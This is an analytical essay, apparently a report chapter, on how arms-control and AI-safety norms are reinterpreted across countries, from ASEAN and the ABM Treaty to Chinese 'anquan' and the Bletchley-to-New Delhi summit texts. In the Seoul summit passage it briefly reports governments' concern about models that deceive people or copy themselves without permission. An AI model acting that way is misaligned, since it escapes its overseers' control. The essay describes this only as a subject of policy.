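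### The dispute in Congress

Congress does not divide neatly by party on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they envision a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have a milder bill that would put independent auditors inside AI laboratories and create a federal "kill switch". Senate Republican leader John Thune was working with Democrats on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

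Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, could keep such bills from a vote. He rejected a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States, and in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* he said that hurried regulation would lose the race. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause binding both countries. In Johnston's terms, Johnson places the dispute with China near the zero-sum end of the scale, and Sanders places it further from that end. Both men grew up in the United States and have access to much the same information about China.

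The United States, like China, probably contains several strategic cultures, with elections deciding which one governs, but this defence of strategic culture leaves the election to explain the change of policy. A slowly changing national culture better explains what stayed the same. Biden's and Trump's administrations both wanted the United States to lead in AI, opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and restricted chip sales to China, although Trump lifted some chip controls before adding the November limits on remote access described in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Relative power predicts all three continuities at least as well as culture does, so they are the kind of evidence that Desch thought worthless.

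### Why Russia and the United States resist the same rules

The United States and Russia have both opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Yet scholars attribute very different beliefs to the two countries, faith in technology to Americans and fear of invasion to Russians. Their shared position may therefore not depend on those beliefs.

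Several of the rival explanations also fail to explain why neither the United States nor Russia seeks limits on AI. Regime type doesn't explain it, because one is a democracy and the other an autocracy. Commercial interest doesn't either, because the United States has the world's most valuable AI companies to protect, while Russia runs its models on imported chips. The simple version of relative power, in which countries seek limits when they lag, fits the United States but not Russia, which lags but doesn't seek them.

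A revised version, in which governments resist limits on weapons they expect to use and benefit from, does better. Russia is fighting a war with drones in Ukraine. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require" completely autonomous systems. The revised version also fits Pakistan and Austria, which want limits and would gain little from a race. Culture could still affect what officials expect from a weapon. Germany, for example, could afford more autonomous weapons than it plans to buy.

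Governments can also refuse the same treaty for different reasons. Suppose engineers found a reliable way to check whether a drone can choose its own targets. Russian officials should become more willing to sign if they object mainly because they expect the West to cheat, but American officials should be no more willing if they object because they have faith in the technology. If neither government changed its position, military usefulness would better explain both refusals.

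### Nine publics on military AI

Cultural differences might show more clearly in public opinion. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate".

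| | AI supports a decision | A human stays in the loop | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies targets for future air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

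People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the system that kills by itself lowest, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. The gap between ratings of lethal and non-lethal uses was wider in Europe than in China and Taiwan, where general support was higher. China and Taiwan are on opposite sides of a possible war, so a simple explanation based on enemies doesn't account for their similarity.

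Jungherr and colleagues then examined which attitudes were associated with support across the six uses. The belief that AI benefits society had the strongest association. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for this belief was associated with 0.45 more points of support. Hawkishness, measured by questions such as whether war is sometimes necessary, came second at 0.17. Moral opposition to machines that kill had almost no association with the overall score (−0.01), though it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

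Countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. The published figures imply that a typical country's average lies about 0.28 points from the overall average, whereas individuals typically lie about 1.25 points from their own country's average. Two people three points apart in their view of AI's benefits would differ by 1.35 points in support, nearly five times the typical gap between a country's average and the overall average. Controlling for people's attitudes reduced the variation between countries by 48 per cent, so countries seem to differ partly because they contain different proportions of hawks and enthusiasts. Some local effects remained. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, for example, people who distrusted Russia supported military AI slightly more.

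The hawkishness questions are close to Johnston's scale for how well force works, so beliefs about force seem to matter to individuals. But these beliefs vary so much within each country that they are a poor basis for claims about what "the Germans" or "the Chinese" think.

Each extra point of perceived risk from AI went with 0.10 points more support for its military use, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The risks included unemployment, manipulation of voters and threats to human existence. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want to face an enemy who has it when their own army doesn't. Another is that people who rate both the risks and the benefits highly simply think AI is important. It's also possible that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. That habit could also explain why confidence in international rules went with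 greater support, again contrary to the researchers' prediction. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

Even a better survey would be weak evidence about officials. Strategic culture in Snyder's sense belongs to specialists, who have trained together, read secret reports and answer for the results of their decisions. Most respondents have little direct knowledge of military AI, and Jungherr and colleagues assume they judge it by their general impressions. The survey also leaves out Russia, India and Israel, whose governments are important to any treaty, and it preceded the Iran war and Mythos. Public opinion may limit what elected governments dare to do. But American policy reversed in January 2025 without a comparable change in public opinion, so knowing what Americans thought would not have helped predict the reversal.

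### Reasons, wording and institutions

Culture explains more about how a government justifies and organises a policy than about which policy it chooses. In the American dispute, both sides appeal to national security. Johnson says that regulation would help China, while Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton urged Democrats to treat AI as an acute security crisis. EU institutions usually defend their rules on grounds of safety and rights. A realist might answer that American politicians talk about security because it wins votes, but would then have to explain why it does so more reliably in the United States than in the EU.

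The institutions changed less than the policy did. Biden's order relied heavily on voluntary commitments from companies. Trump's order of June 2026 did too, and it ruled out any mandatory licence for new models, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The EU, meanwhile, had made its rules binding. American law partly explains the difference, because new regulation would have to come from Congress, but Congress could have passed it under either president and had not. Reluctance to license a new industry may well be cultural, but it reflects beliefs about markets and the state, which are only loosely connected with beliefs about war.

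The evidence from official wording is mixed. Hegseth's Pentagon kept the phrase "responsible AI" but redefined it to exclude models with "ideological 'tuning'". The meaning changed with the administration, much too fast for a slowly changing culture to explain. The phrase itself may have survived partly because of military habit, or just because so many existing documents contain it.

This narrower claim about culture can be tested. It implies that an American president who wanted to slow AI down would still present the policy as protecting the country from China, and would begin by asking companies for promises. If Congress instead passed the Sanders–Casar ban, and its supporters won the argument by appealing to the safety of all humanity, culture would have failed to predict the policy's justification and institutions as well as its direction.

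## How arms-control norms change when they cross borders

If culture mainly influences how governments justify and organise their policies, its influence should be easiest to see when they adopt a rule written abroad, because officials have to defend the rule to their own public and find an institution to run it. Governments have long borrowed arms-control rules in this way. They have signed the same treaty and understood it differently, and some have praised a whole rule while applying only the parts that required no sacrifice.

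Norm translation is any change in a norm's meaning as another country takes it up. Localisation, its most deliberate form, means reworking a foreign norm to fit local beliefs.

### How localisation works

In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya (2004) borrowed the idea of localisation from historians of Southeast Asia. Earlier historians thought Indian religious and political ideas had reached the region through conquest or trade, but the Dutch historian Jacob van Leur argued that local rulers had sought them out because they were useful. A ruler who presented himself as the universal sovereign of Hindu tradition gained an authority that local religion could not give him. He could also keep the older belief that rulers possess a special spiritual energy, and this belief remained dominant.

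Acharya argues that modern officials treat foreign norms in much the same way. They compare a proposed norm with their existing beliefs and practices, which he calls their cognitive prior. Any who see a use for the norm try to make it acceptable to the rest. They may frame it in familiar language, or graft it onto an older norm that forbids something similar. Campaigners against chemical weapons, for example, appealed to the much older norm against poison. Officials may also prune the norm, keeping the parts that fit and discarding the rest. Foreign campaigners can do the framing and grafting themselves, but Acharya uses the word "localisation" only when local people take the lead.

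Localisation is most likely when officials think their institutions are sound but cannot handle a new problem. If people already consider a practice discredited, a foreign norm may replace it completely. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded around 1900 because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve the position of women. A campaign against female circumcision in Kenya failed in the 1930s because nationalists regarded the practice as part of their identity.

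It also helps if the norm has local supporters whom nobody can dismiss as foreign agents, if they can graft it onto an older local norm, and if adopting it would raise the standing of local institutions. People who consider their region unique are especially likely to rework a norm, because they are used to adapting foreign ideas.

Acharya expects a foreign norm to meet resistance at first. Respected insiders then take it up and present it as their own. Local officials adjust both the norm and their own practices, creating new institutions that still look local and win recognition abroad. Over many years the foreign norm may displace the local one, though often it never does.

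### Two proposals to ASEAN

Acharya tests the theory on two proposals that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) debated in the 1990s. The first began between 1986 and 1990, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and the foreign ministers of Canada and Australia each suggested a security institution for Asia and the Pacific, modelled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. They drew on the European norm of common security, which holds that rivals are safer when they reassure one another than when they compete for military advantage. The European conference had binding rules on military transparency, backed by inspections, and treated human rights as part of international security.

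ASEAN's members disliked almost all of this. They avoided military cooperation, preferred informal agreements to legal ones, and had an official policy of minimising outside powers' role in the region. Ali Alatas, a former Indonesian foreign minister, later said, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia."

A network of Southeast Asian think tanks then took up the idea. In its discussions with Western scholars, common security became "cooperative security", which still included rivals and rejected deterrence but dropped the legal obligations and the link with domestic politics. This version fit easily with ASEAN's existing refusal to become a military alliance. It also offered ASEAN a leading role in a much larger region, just when the settlement of the Cambodian conflict had left it without its main task.

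The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with China, Japan, Russia and the United States among its members. Its measures were voluntary, it had no secretariat, and ministers met only in ASEAN countries. Its planners replaced the term "conflict resolution", which they found too Western, with "elaboration of approaches to conflicts". ASEAN gave up its policy on outside powers, which already divided its members, but kept its rule that members not interfere in one another's domestic affairs.

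The second proposal challenged that rule. After the Asian financial crisis began in 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, called for "flexible engagement", which would let members openly discuss a neighbour's domestic affairs if these harmed the region. He drew on Western ideas about humanitarian intervention and human rights but left out much of their content, including sanctions and coercion.

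Most of the other governments still refused. Singapore's foreign minister, S. Jayakumar, credited non-interference with preventing war between ASEAN members. Pitsuwan had no older norm to build on, the think tanks were divided, and his colleagues saw him as an agent of the West. ASEAN did create the Troika, a group of ministers for political crises, but told it not to interfere in members' internal affairs.

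The self-interest of ASEAN's leaders explains both outcomes better than a simple theory of power, which would have predicted the opposite in each case. Washington at first opposed the regional forum, which succeeded, while flexible engagement failed even though it was closer to what the United States and the EU wanted. Cooperative security involved attending meetings, whereas flexible engagement would have let neighbours criticise how ASEAN's leaders governed, and several of those leaders ran repressive states. Self-interest also explains why ASEAN dropped the inspections and human rights provisions, which would have constrained its governments most.

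Acharya's theory is more useful for explaining the forum's design. Governments that only wanted to avoid constraints could have rejected the proposal, as they rejected Pitsuwan's. They created a new institution because local experts had found a version of the proposal that suited ASEAN's habits and raised its prestige. The theory could become circular if a scholar called a local norm strong merely because it survived. Acharya partly avoids this by showing that, before the proposals arrived, ASEAN's members broadly supported non-interference but disagreed about outside powers.

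### Disputes over application and validity

Research on localisation usually traces a norm from an international text to a local version. *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch, 2017) argues that local disputes can also change the international norm. In its example, Brazil and other countries argued that patent rules should allow cheap copies of AIDS drugs, and the international interpretation of the rules changed as a result.

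Zimmermann and her co-authors call the disagreement over patents on medicines a dispute over application, because most of the governments involved accepted that such patents were legitimate and argued about what the rules required in a health emergency. A government that rejected patents on medicines altogether would be disputing the norm's validity.

Disputes over how a norm applies usually strengthen it. People who argue about whether a rule covers a particular case are treating the rule as binding, and their argument helps establish what counts as a violation. Disputes over whether a norm is valid can destroy it, but they can also lead other governments to defend it. When several African states attacked the International Criminal Court, for example, other members had to decide how much they valued the court.

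Governments that reject a norm have good reason to present their objection as a dispute over what the norm covers. A general who says that torture is acceptable will lose allies, so he may instead say that his interrogators' methods are not torture. If he says this about every method, he accepts the ban in name only. An observer could test whether he really accepts it by asking him to name something his own side would like to do that he agrees the ban forbids.

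### Small arms in Southeast Asia, Cambodia and Kosovo

Norms about small arms, such as rifles and pistols, leave governments much room for interpretation. They cover collecting weapons from civilians, regulating guns, guarding army stockpiles, and being open about which weapons the state owns. States have struggled even to agree on a definition of small arms.

According to *Winning the post-war* (Tholens, 2019), a 2008 article by the political scientist David Capie found that Southeast Asian governments treated small arms control as a way to strengthen the state against traffickers, armed groups and civilians. They largely ignored the demand for openness about their own weapons. Capie's earlier survey of all ten ASEAN countries had found that legally owned weapons were leaking onto the black market, so these governments neglected a part of the norm that addressed a real source of the problem.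 Zimmermann and colleagues cite Capie's work as evidence that governments can use localisation to ward off outside interference. For example, a government with its own small arms programme can tell foreign inspectors that they aren't needed.

Capie also warns against seeing localisation where it has not happened. In *The Responsibility to Protect Norm in Southeast Asia* (2012), he examines the norm that states must protect their people from mass atrocities and that other states may act if they fail. Some governments in the region had adopted the norm's language, but Capie concludes that they had not localised it, because its main advocates were still outsiders and no regional institution had taken it up.

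Tholens compares two programmes to collect weapons after wars, one in Cambodia and one in Kosovo, which took place in roughly the same years with similar budgets. The EU's programme in Cambodia, which ran from 2000 to 2006, helped to collect about 142,000 weapons. In 2003 a campaign by the UN's development agency in Kosovo collected 155, fewer than one in 2,000 of the 330,000 to 460,000 weapons that researchers estimated people there held illegally. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the Cambodian programme lasted several years and also disarmed armed groups, while the Kosovo figure comes from a single campaign.

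Tholens attributes the difference to localisation, which happens in two steps. Foreign staff first adapt a programme to local politics, and domestic leaders then connect it to a story about what kind of nation and state the country is.

In Cambodia, EU staff worked through two influential generals in the police and the army, whom they came to address as "brother". Permits that normally took three months then took a week. Local meetings took place in pagodas, where Buddhist monks endorsed the slogan "put down your weapons, pick up the dharma" (Buddhist teaching). Prime Minister Hun Sen's party described Cambodians as peaceful farmers who naturally obeyed their rulers. Together, these messages could make giving up a gun seem both virtuous and patriotic.

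In Kosovo, foreign officials ran the territory and avoided local politics while its independence from Serbia remained unsettled. They presented disarmament as a step towards becoming modern Europeans. The parties that had grown out of the Kosovo Liberation Army based their legitimacy on armed resistance, and towns put up statues of its commanders carrying large guns. Their more pacifist rivals did not dare campaign for disarmament. One interviewee in the Kosovo parliament had a brother who worried that the family's house in the capital had no gun.

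These stories probably affected how people felt about handing in a gun. But Cambodia also had a government that had defeated its armed rivals and stood to gain from disarming everyone else, while Kosovars had no state of their own to rely on for defence. Tholens acknowledges that Kosovars may have feared another war with Serbia and that Cambodians may have been tired of war, but answers that Cambodia was hardly secure in 2000 either. The two cases differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much the stories alone mattered.

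Cambodia's programme succeeded, but it also changed the norm. The gun law banned civilian ownership but let certain senior officials keep licensed weapons, partly because the head of the licensing office would otherwise have lost income from unofficial fees. Powerful people and their bodyguards became some of the main abusers of guns. The programme disarmed farmers without making the state much more accountable, and Capie found a similar result elsewhere in the region.

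### American theory and the ABM Treaty

In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of American economists and scientists developed the modern theory of nuclear arms control. The economist Thomas Schelling was among the best known. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes the group as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and whom policymakers treat as authorities. They helped persuade Washington of the counterintuitive idea that limiting defences could make both superpowers safer.

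Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities, so neither side gains by striking first. If one side then builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles, it has a reason to strike first, because the defence could stop the 100 that survive a surprise attack but would be of little use against all 1,000. The other side knows this, so it will build more missiles, and in a crisis it may fire them before it loses them.

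This theory had to win support at home first. Adler stresses that its advocates were a coalition of factions united against intellectual and political rivals. Many senior American officers thought the theory odd, because it seemed to imply that they should not aim at Soviet forces. Calling it "the American view" would therefore be misleading, as would speaking of a single Chinese strategic culture.

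Soviet scientists encountered the argument against missile defence in official talks and at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons. The Soviet government rejected it at first. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers that defence was moral. But in 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which let each country defend only two sites, later reduced to one.

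Adler attributes the treaty to the spread of the American experts' ideas, first to their own government and then to Moscow. Soviet leaders also had simpler reasons to sign, since missile defences were expensive and the United States might have won a race to build them. Snyder found in 1977 that Soviet thinking on limited war still differed greatly from American theory, so Moscow had not adopted the whole theory. The Soviet Union also kept its missile defences around Moscow. The experts' ideas help explain why the two governments thought of limiting defences at all, although self-interest can explain why Soviet leaders accepted a limit.

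Later, Soviet experts localised a Western idea more openly. Acharya cites research by Geoffrey Wiseman on non-provocative defence, the idea that an army should be able to defend its country but poorly equipped to invade another. Supporters of the idea in the Soviet defence community revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history so that critics could not accuse them of copying the West.

### Participation and strategic stability in China

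For years China denounced arms control as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. It began taking part in the Geneva disarmament conference in 1980, joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Johnston has asked whether Chinese officials changed their beliefs or only their tactics. In the mid-1990s he thought tactics explained most of the change, since China had mainly joined agreements that required it to give up little.

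The test ban was a greater sacrifice for China because it would preserve a large American advantage in knowledge: China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. Johnston later argued that China signed partly because its diplomats did not want it to be seen blocking a treaty most other countries wanted. Taking part in negotiations had given them a reputation to protect and colleagues whose opinion mattered to them. On this account, a government can accept a limit before it believes in the theory behind it. However, China finished a last series of tests before it signed, and neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

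The ASEAN Regional Forum provides some evidence of a deeper change. China at first feared that its neighbours would use the forum to gang up against its territorial claims. In the late 1990s, a Chinese analyst told Acharya in an interview that China was learning a new, less adversarial form of cooperation. But Chinese officials told him that they had accepted the forum largely because it would not organise joint defence or give the United States a special role. China therefore joined only after ASEAN had removed the features China disliked, and its later conduct in the South China Sea suggests that the analyst was too optimistic.

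The three largest nuclear powers have learned to use the same vocabulary, but they still have different ideas of strategic stability. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to seek a balance that would remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, which was close to Schelling's meaning. Their views have since diverged. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and said that its defences were meant for states such as North Korea. Russian officials count missile defences and precise conventional weapons as threats to stability because these could weaken Russia's nuclear forces without a nuclear attack.

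Chinese officials use the term even more broadly. In a 2016 joint statement, China and Russia rejected a purely nuclear definition and included political conduct, such as respect for other states' interests and restraint in the use of force. Since 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

An American official who proposes talks on stability probably wants to discuss how many missiles each side has and how quickly it could launch them. A Chinese official may take this as a request for China to reveal its smaller arsenal to a stronger rival, and may reply by asking for an American promise not to strike first or an end to arms sales to Taiwan. China suspended nuclear talks over such sales in 2024.

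Culture may contribute to these differences, but each government also defines stability in a way that covers the other side's advantages. The United States leads in missile defence and has powerful conventional forces, and it prefers a definition that leaves both out. If the American lead in these weapons disappeared and Washington began to call them destabilising, relative power would be a better explanation than culture.

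### The chemical taboo and the nuclear ban

The norm against chemical weapons has spread more widely than most arms-control norms. The Hague conventions banned poison before armies used gas in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession too and created an inspectorate. More than 190 states have joined, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

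Governments have argued about the limits of the norm against chemical weapons throughout its history. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and said that the Geneva Protocol did not cover them. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention partly resolved this dispute over how the norm applied by banning tear gas in war while allowing the police to use it. Other governments attach their own conditions to the norm. Egypt, for example, has not joined the convention, citing Israel's nuclear weapons.

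Governments still break the ban on chemical weapons, but they rarely defend doing so. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, Syria's government denied responsibility and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the threat of American air strikes. A denial suggests that the accused government expects others to regard the act as wrong and sees no advantage in arguing with them, though it is poor evidence that the government shares that view.

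Supporters of a nuclear ban hoped to repeat the success of the landmine treaty. Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, trace the campaign to a 2005 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There, the Bush administration, with support from Russia and France, refused to honour promises on disarmament because an earlier government had made them in different circumstances. Campaigners concluded that they needed a process without vetoes, like the one that had produced the landmine treaty.

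Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban used many of the techniques that Acharya describes. With help from the International Committee of the Red Cross, they framed nuclear weapons as a humanitarian danger. They also compared nuclear weapons with biological and chemical weapons and asked why the most destructive of the three was the only one without a ban. States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 without the nuclear powers, and it came into force in 2021.

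Müller and Wunderlich argue that the new treaty resulted from an existing split rather than causing it. Both sides accept a duty to disarm but disagree about how to apply it. The treaty's supporters consider the duty unconditional. American officials say the security environment has to improve first, while Russia, China and France speak of "stability and equal security for all". The deeper dispute is about whether nuclear deterrence is valid at all. The supporters think it is immoral because of what the weapons do to people, while their opponents, who govern more than half of the world's population, think it prevents war.

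Grafting worked better against gas than against nuclear weapons mainly because the great powers could manage without gas. Gas was hard to control on the battlefield, and they had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute. Even governments with a strong humanitarian tradition hesitated when a nuclear ban affected their own security. Norway, a NATO member, helped fund the main group campaigning for the ban from 2010 to 2013 but didn't join the treaty, and neither did Sweden or Switzerland.

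The campaign also lacked the insiders that Acharya considers essential. Its methods, such as winning over city councils and shaming banks that finance nuclear weapons, work best in democracies. Müller and Wunderlich note that its lists of cities and companies contain hardly any Russian or Chinese names. They think such an uneven campaign could divide Western societies while leaving Moscow and Beijing almost untouched. A Russian or Chinese expert who called for the ban at home would probably look like an agent of foreigners, as Pitsuwan did in ASEAN, and would run far greater risks than he did.

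### Adaptation, symbolic adoption and refusal

A government that changes an arms-control norm may be adapting it to work locally or weakening it so that it no longer constrains the government. Officials describe both as respect for national conditions, so their speeches are a poor guide to which is happening. The cases suggest some better signs.

| | Adaptation | Symbolic adoption | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
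| Who argues for the norm at home | Officials or experts whom colleagues trust | Mostly foreigners and the people they fund | Hardly anyone with influence |
| What changes | Duties, staff and routine practice | Vocabulary, or bodies that can do little | Nothing, or the government backs a rival norm |
| What officials prune | Parts that clash with local practice, while some limits on the government remain | Nearly every part that would limit the government | The whole norm |
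| How the government answers an accusation | It argues about the rule's scope and sometimes changes its conduct | It denies everything or finds an exception each time | It says the rule is wrong or does not bind it |
| What happens when outside money or pressure ends | The practice continues | The practice lapses | There is no practice to continue |

No single sign is enough to classify how a region has responded to an outside norm. ASEAN's Troika was a new body, but ministers had forbidden it to discuss the matters that caused most of the region's crises, so it was largely symbolic. The ASEAN Regional Forum is harder to classify because it had trusted local supporters and gave ASEAN a new task, but its voluntary rules hardly limited anyone.

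One government can also treat parts of the same norm differently. Cambodia's leaders adapted the rule that civilians should give up their guns, and thousands of people did so. They also adopted the rule that officials should answer for their own guns, but mostly on paper. Evaluators would therefore call the programme a success if they counted only the weapons handed in, or a sham if they looked only at the exemptions.

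Symbolic adoption sometimes becomes real, because citizens and other governments can hold officials to promises they never meant to keep. Adaptation can also weaken, as when a new government disowns its predecessor's promises. It is therefore safest to judge whether a government has really accepted a norm after the norm has required it to give up something it wanted. In arms control this can take decades, and a government that expects never to face such a choice loses little by signing.

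## How AI safety norms are reinterpreted from one country to another

Civilian AI safety norms are so recent that few governments have had to give up anything for them. The first international agreement on the dangers of the most advanced models dates from November 2023, but governments have already changed its meaning, sometimes just by translating it.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

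Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security." English speakers usually use the first for accidents and the second for threats from enemies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that the word blurs the line between the extreme risks that foreigners discuss under "AI safety" and a much wider set of concerns, from cybersecurity to politically sensitive content. A Chinese official who reports progress on AI *anquan* may mean that a model refuses to help someone make a virus, or that it refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

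Translators have to pick one English word when a Chinese term has several possible equivalents. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, presented a proposal in Chinese and English in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reproduces both versions, which differ slightly.

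| Chinese version, translated literally | Association's English version |
|---|---|
| Raise the level at which AI is *anquan*, controllable and reliable | "improve AI safety, controllability, and reliability" |
| Support an international network for research on AI *anquan* technology | "establishing international AI security research networks" |
| Give early warning of AI systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks | "set early warning thresholds" for such systems |
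| Combat the making and spreading of false information | "combat the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" |

The first two phrases come from the same paragraph, where *anquan* becomes "safety" in one English sentence and "security" in the next. The third difference matters more. A threshold is fixed in advance, so an outsider can tell when a model has crossed it, but the Chinese version calls only for a warning. The meaning of the fourth phrase depends on who decides what is false. A British official might think of fake accounts run from abroad, while a Chinese censor might include an accurate report that the Party has labelled a rumour. These two officials could endorse the proposal and expect different things from it, even if the translators did not mean to mislead anyone.

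Chinese regulators also make use at home of the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) has "safety" in its English title, but its first principle calls for "equal emphasis on development and security". The phrase comes from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (Chinese text on Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity website). The title of a national standard for chatbots and similar services, in force since November 2025, uses *anquan* twice. An American translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), renders it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that parts of this official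 idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

The use of one Chinese word for both safety and security is poor evidence of a peculiarly Chinese way of thinking. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that English is unusual in separating the two ideas. German, Spanish and Russian also have one common word for both, and not all of their speakers' governments censor chatbots. Specialists can deal with the ambiguity once they notice it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, uses "safety/security". The Tsinghua centre and Brookings have published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

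### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments that have both words have also moved away from "safety". The change shows in the texts of four summits.

| Summit | Main danger named | Added or dropped | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of the most capable models | First text of the series | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
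| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Added thresholds for severe risk, and innovation and inclusivity as goals | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 and the EU. China signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access to AI; on safety, only false information | Added jobs and energy; dropped catastrophic harm and thresholds | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the United States or Britain |
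| New Delhi, February 2026 | No specific danger; the main concern is access | Added shared resources and training; dropped the words "safety" and "risk" | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia |

Britain chose the subject of the first AI safety summit and invited China despite criticism. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It also says that national policies may differ according to circumstances and laws, which allowed signatories to reinterpret it from the start. Signing it committed China to little. Ten countries, the EU and a group of mostly American companies, but not China, joined a separate understanding that governments and companies would work together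 on testing, recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

The Seoul texts are the most specific of the series. In the ministers' statement, included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), governments described models that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the next summit. In their own declaration, the leaders put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety and promised to promote "democratic values", which the Chinese government would have found awkward to endorse.

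The Paris statement contains no thresholds. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published praises the first two summits and "notes" the voluntary promises that companies made there, but the only AI risk it commits to keep addressing is to "information integrity". Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from safety as the main frame. Britain and the United States refused to sign, for different reasons. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain wanted more on national security, while the United States reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity and diversity and the emphasis on multilateral work.

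A year later both of them endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. The "Secure and Trusted AI" section of the text, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), recommends technical solutions and industry-led measures. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The companies' promises also changed subject, to data on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

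American support for this text was consistent with American hostility to international rules. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, credited Vice President Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" in Paris. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because its objection to the Paris text applied at least as well to this one. Britain may have cared more about whether the United States signed than about the wording.

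Texts endorsed by more governments contained weaker commitments on dangerous models. This is partly because Britain invited fewer countries to its summit than India did. The hosts' interests explain much of the rest. India wanted cheaper access to AI, and CNAS found that many developing countries already distrusted safety rules. Strategic culture adds little to this explanation, because the United States signed the texts with the strongest warnings about AI under Biden and the one with the weakest under Trump, although its strategic culture had not changed.

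### Testing by state institutes

At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an institute where government scientists would test advanced models. Until then, governments had mostly relied on what companies told them. A tester might ask a model for help with a cyberattack, measure how much further a novice gets with that help than without it, and tell the company about the weaknesses before release.

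Britain was the first to rename its AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in the week of the Paris summit. The Center for AI Policy feared a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The government said the institute would not work on freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. But its scientists continued their central work of testing models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and for loss of control, and by the end of 2025 they had tested more than 30. The new name made this work easier to defend to people who associated "safety" with censorship or red tape.

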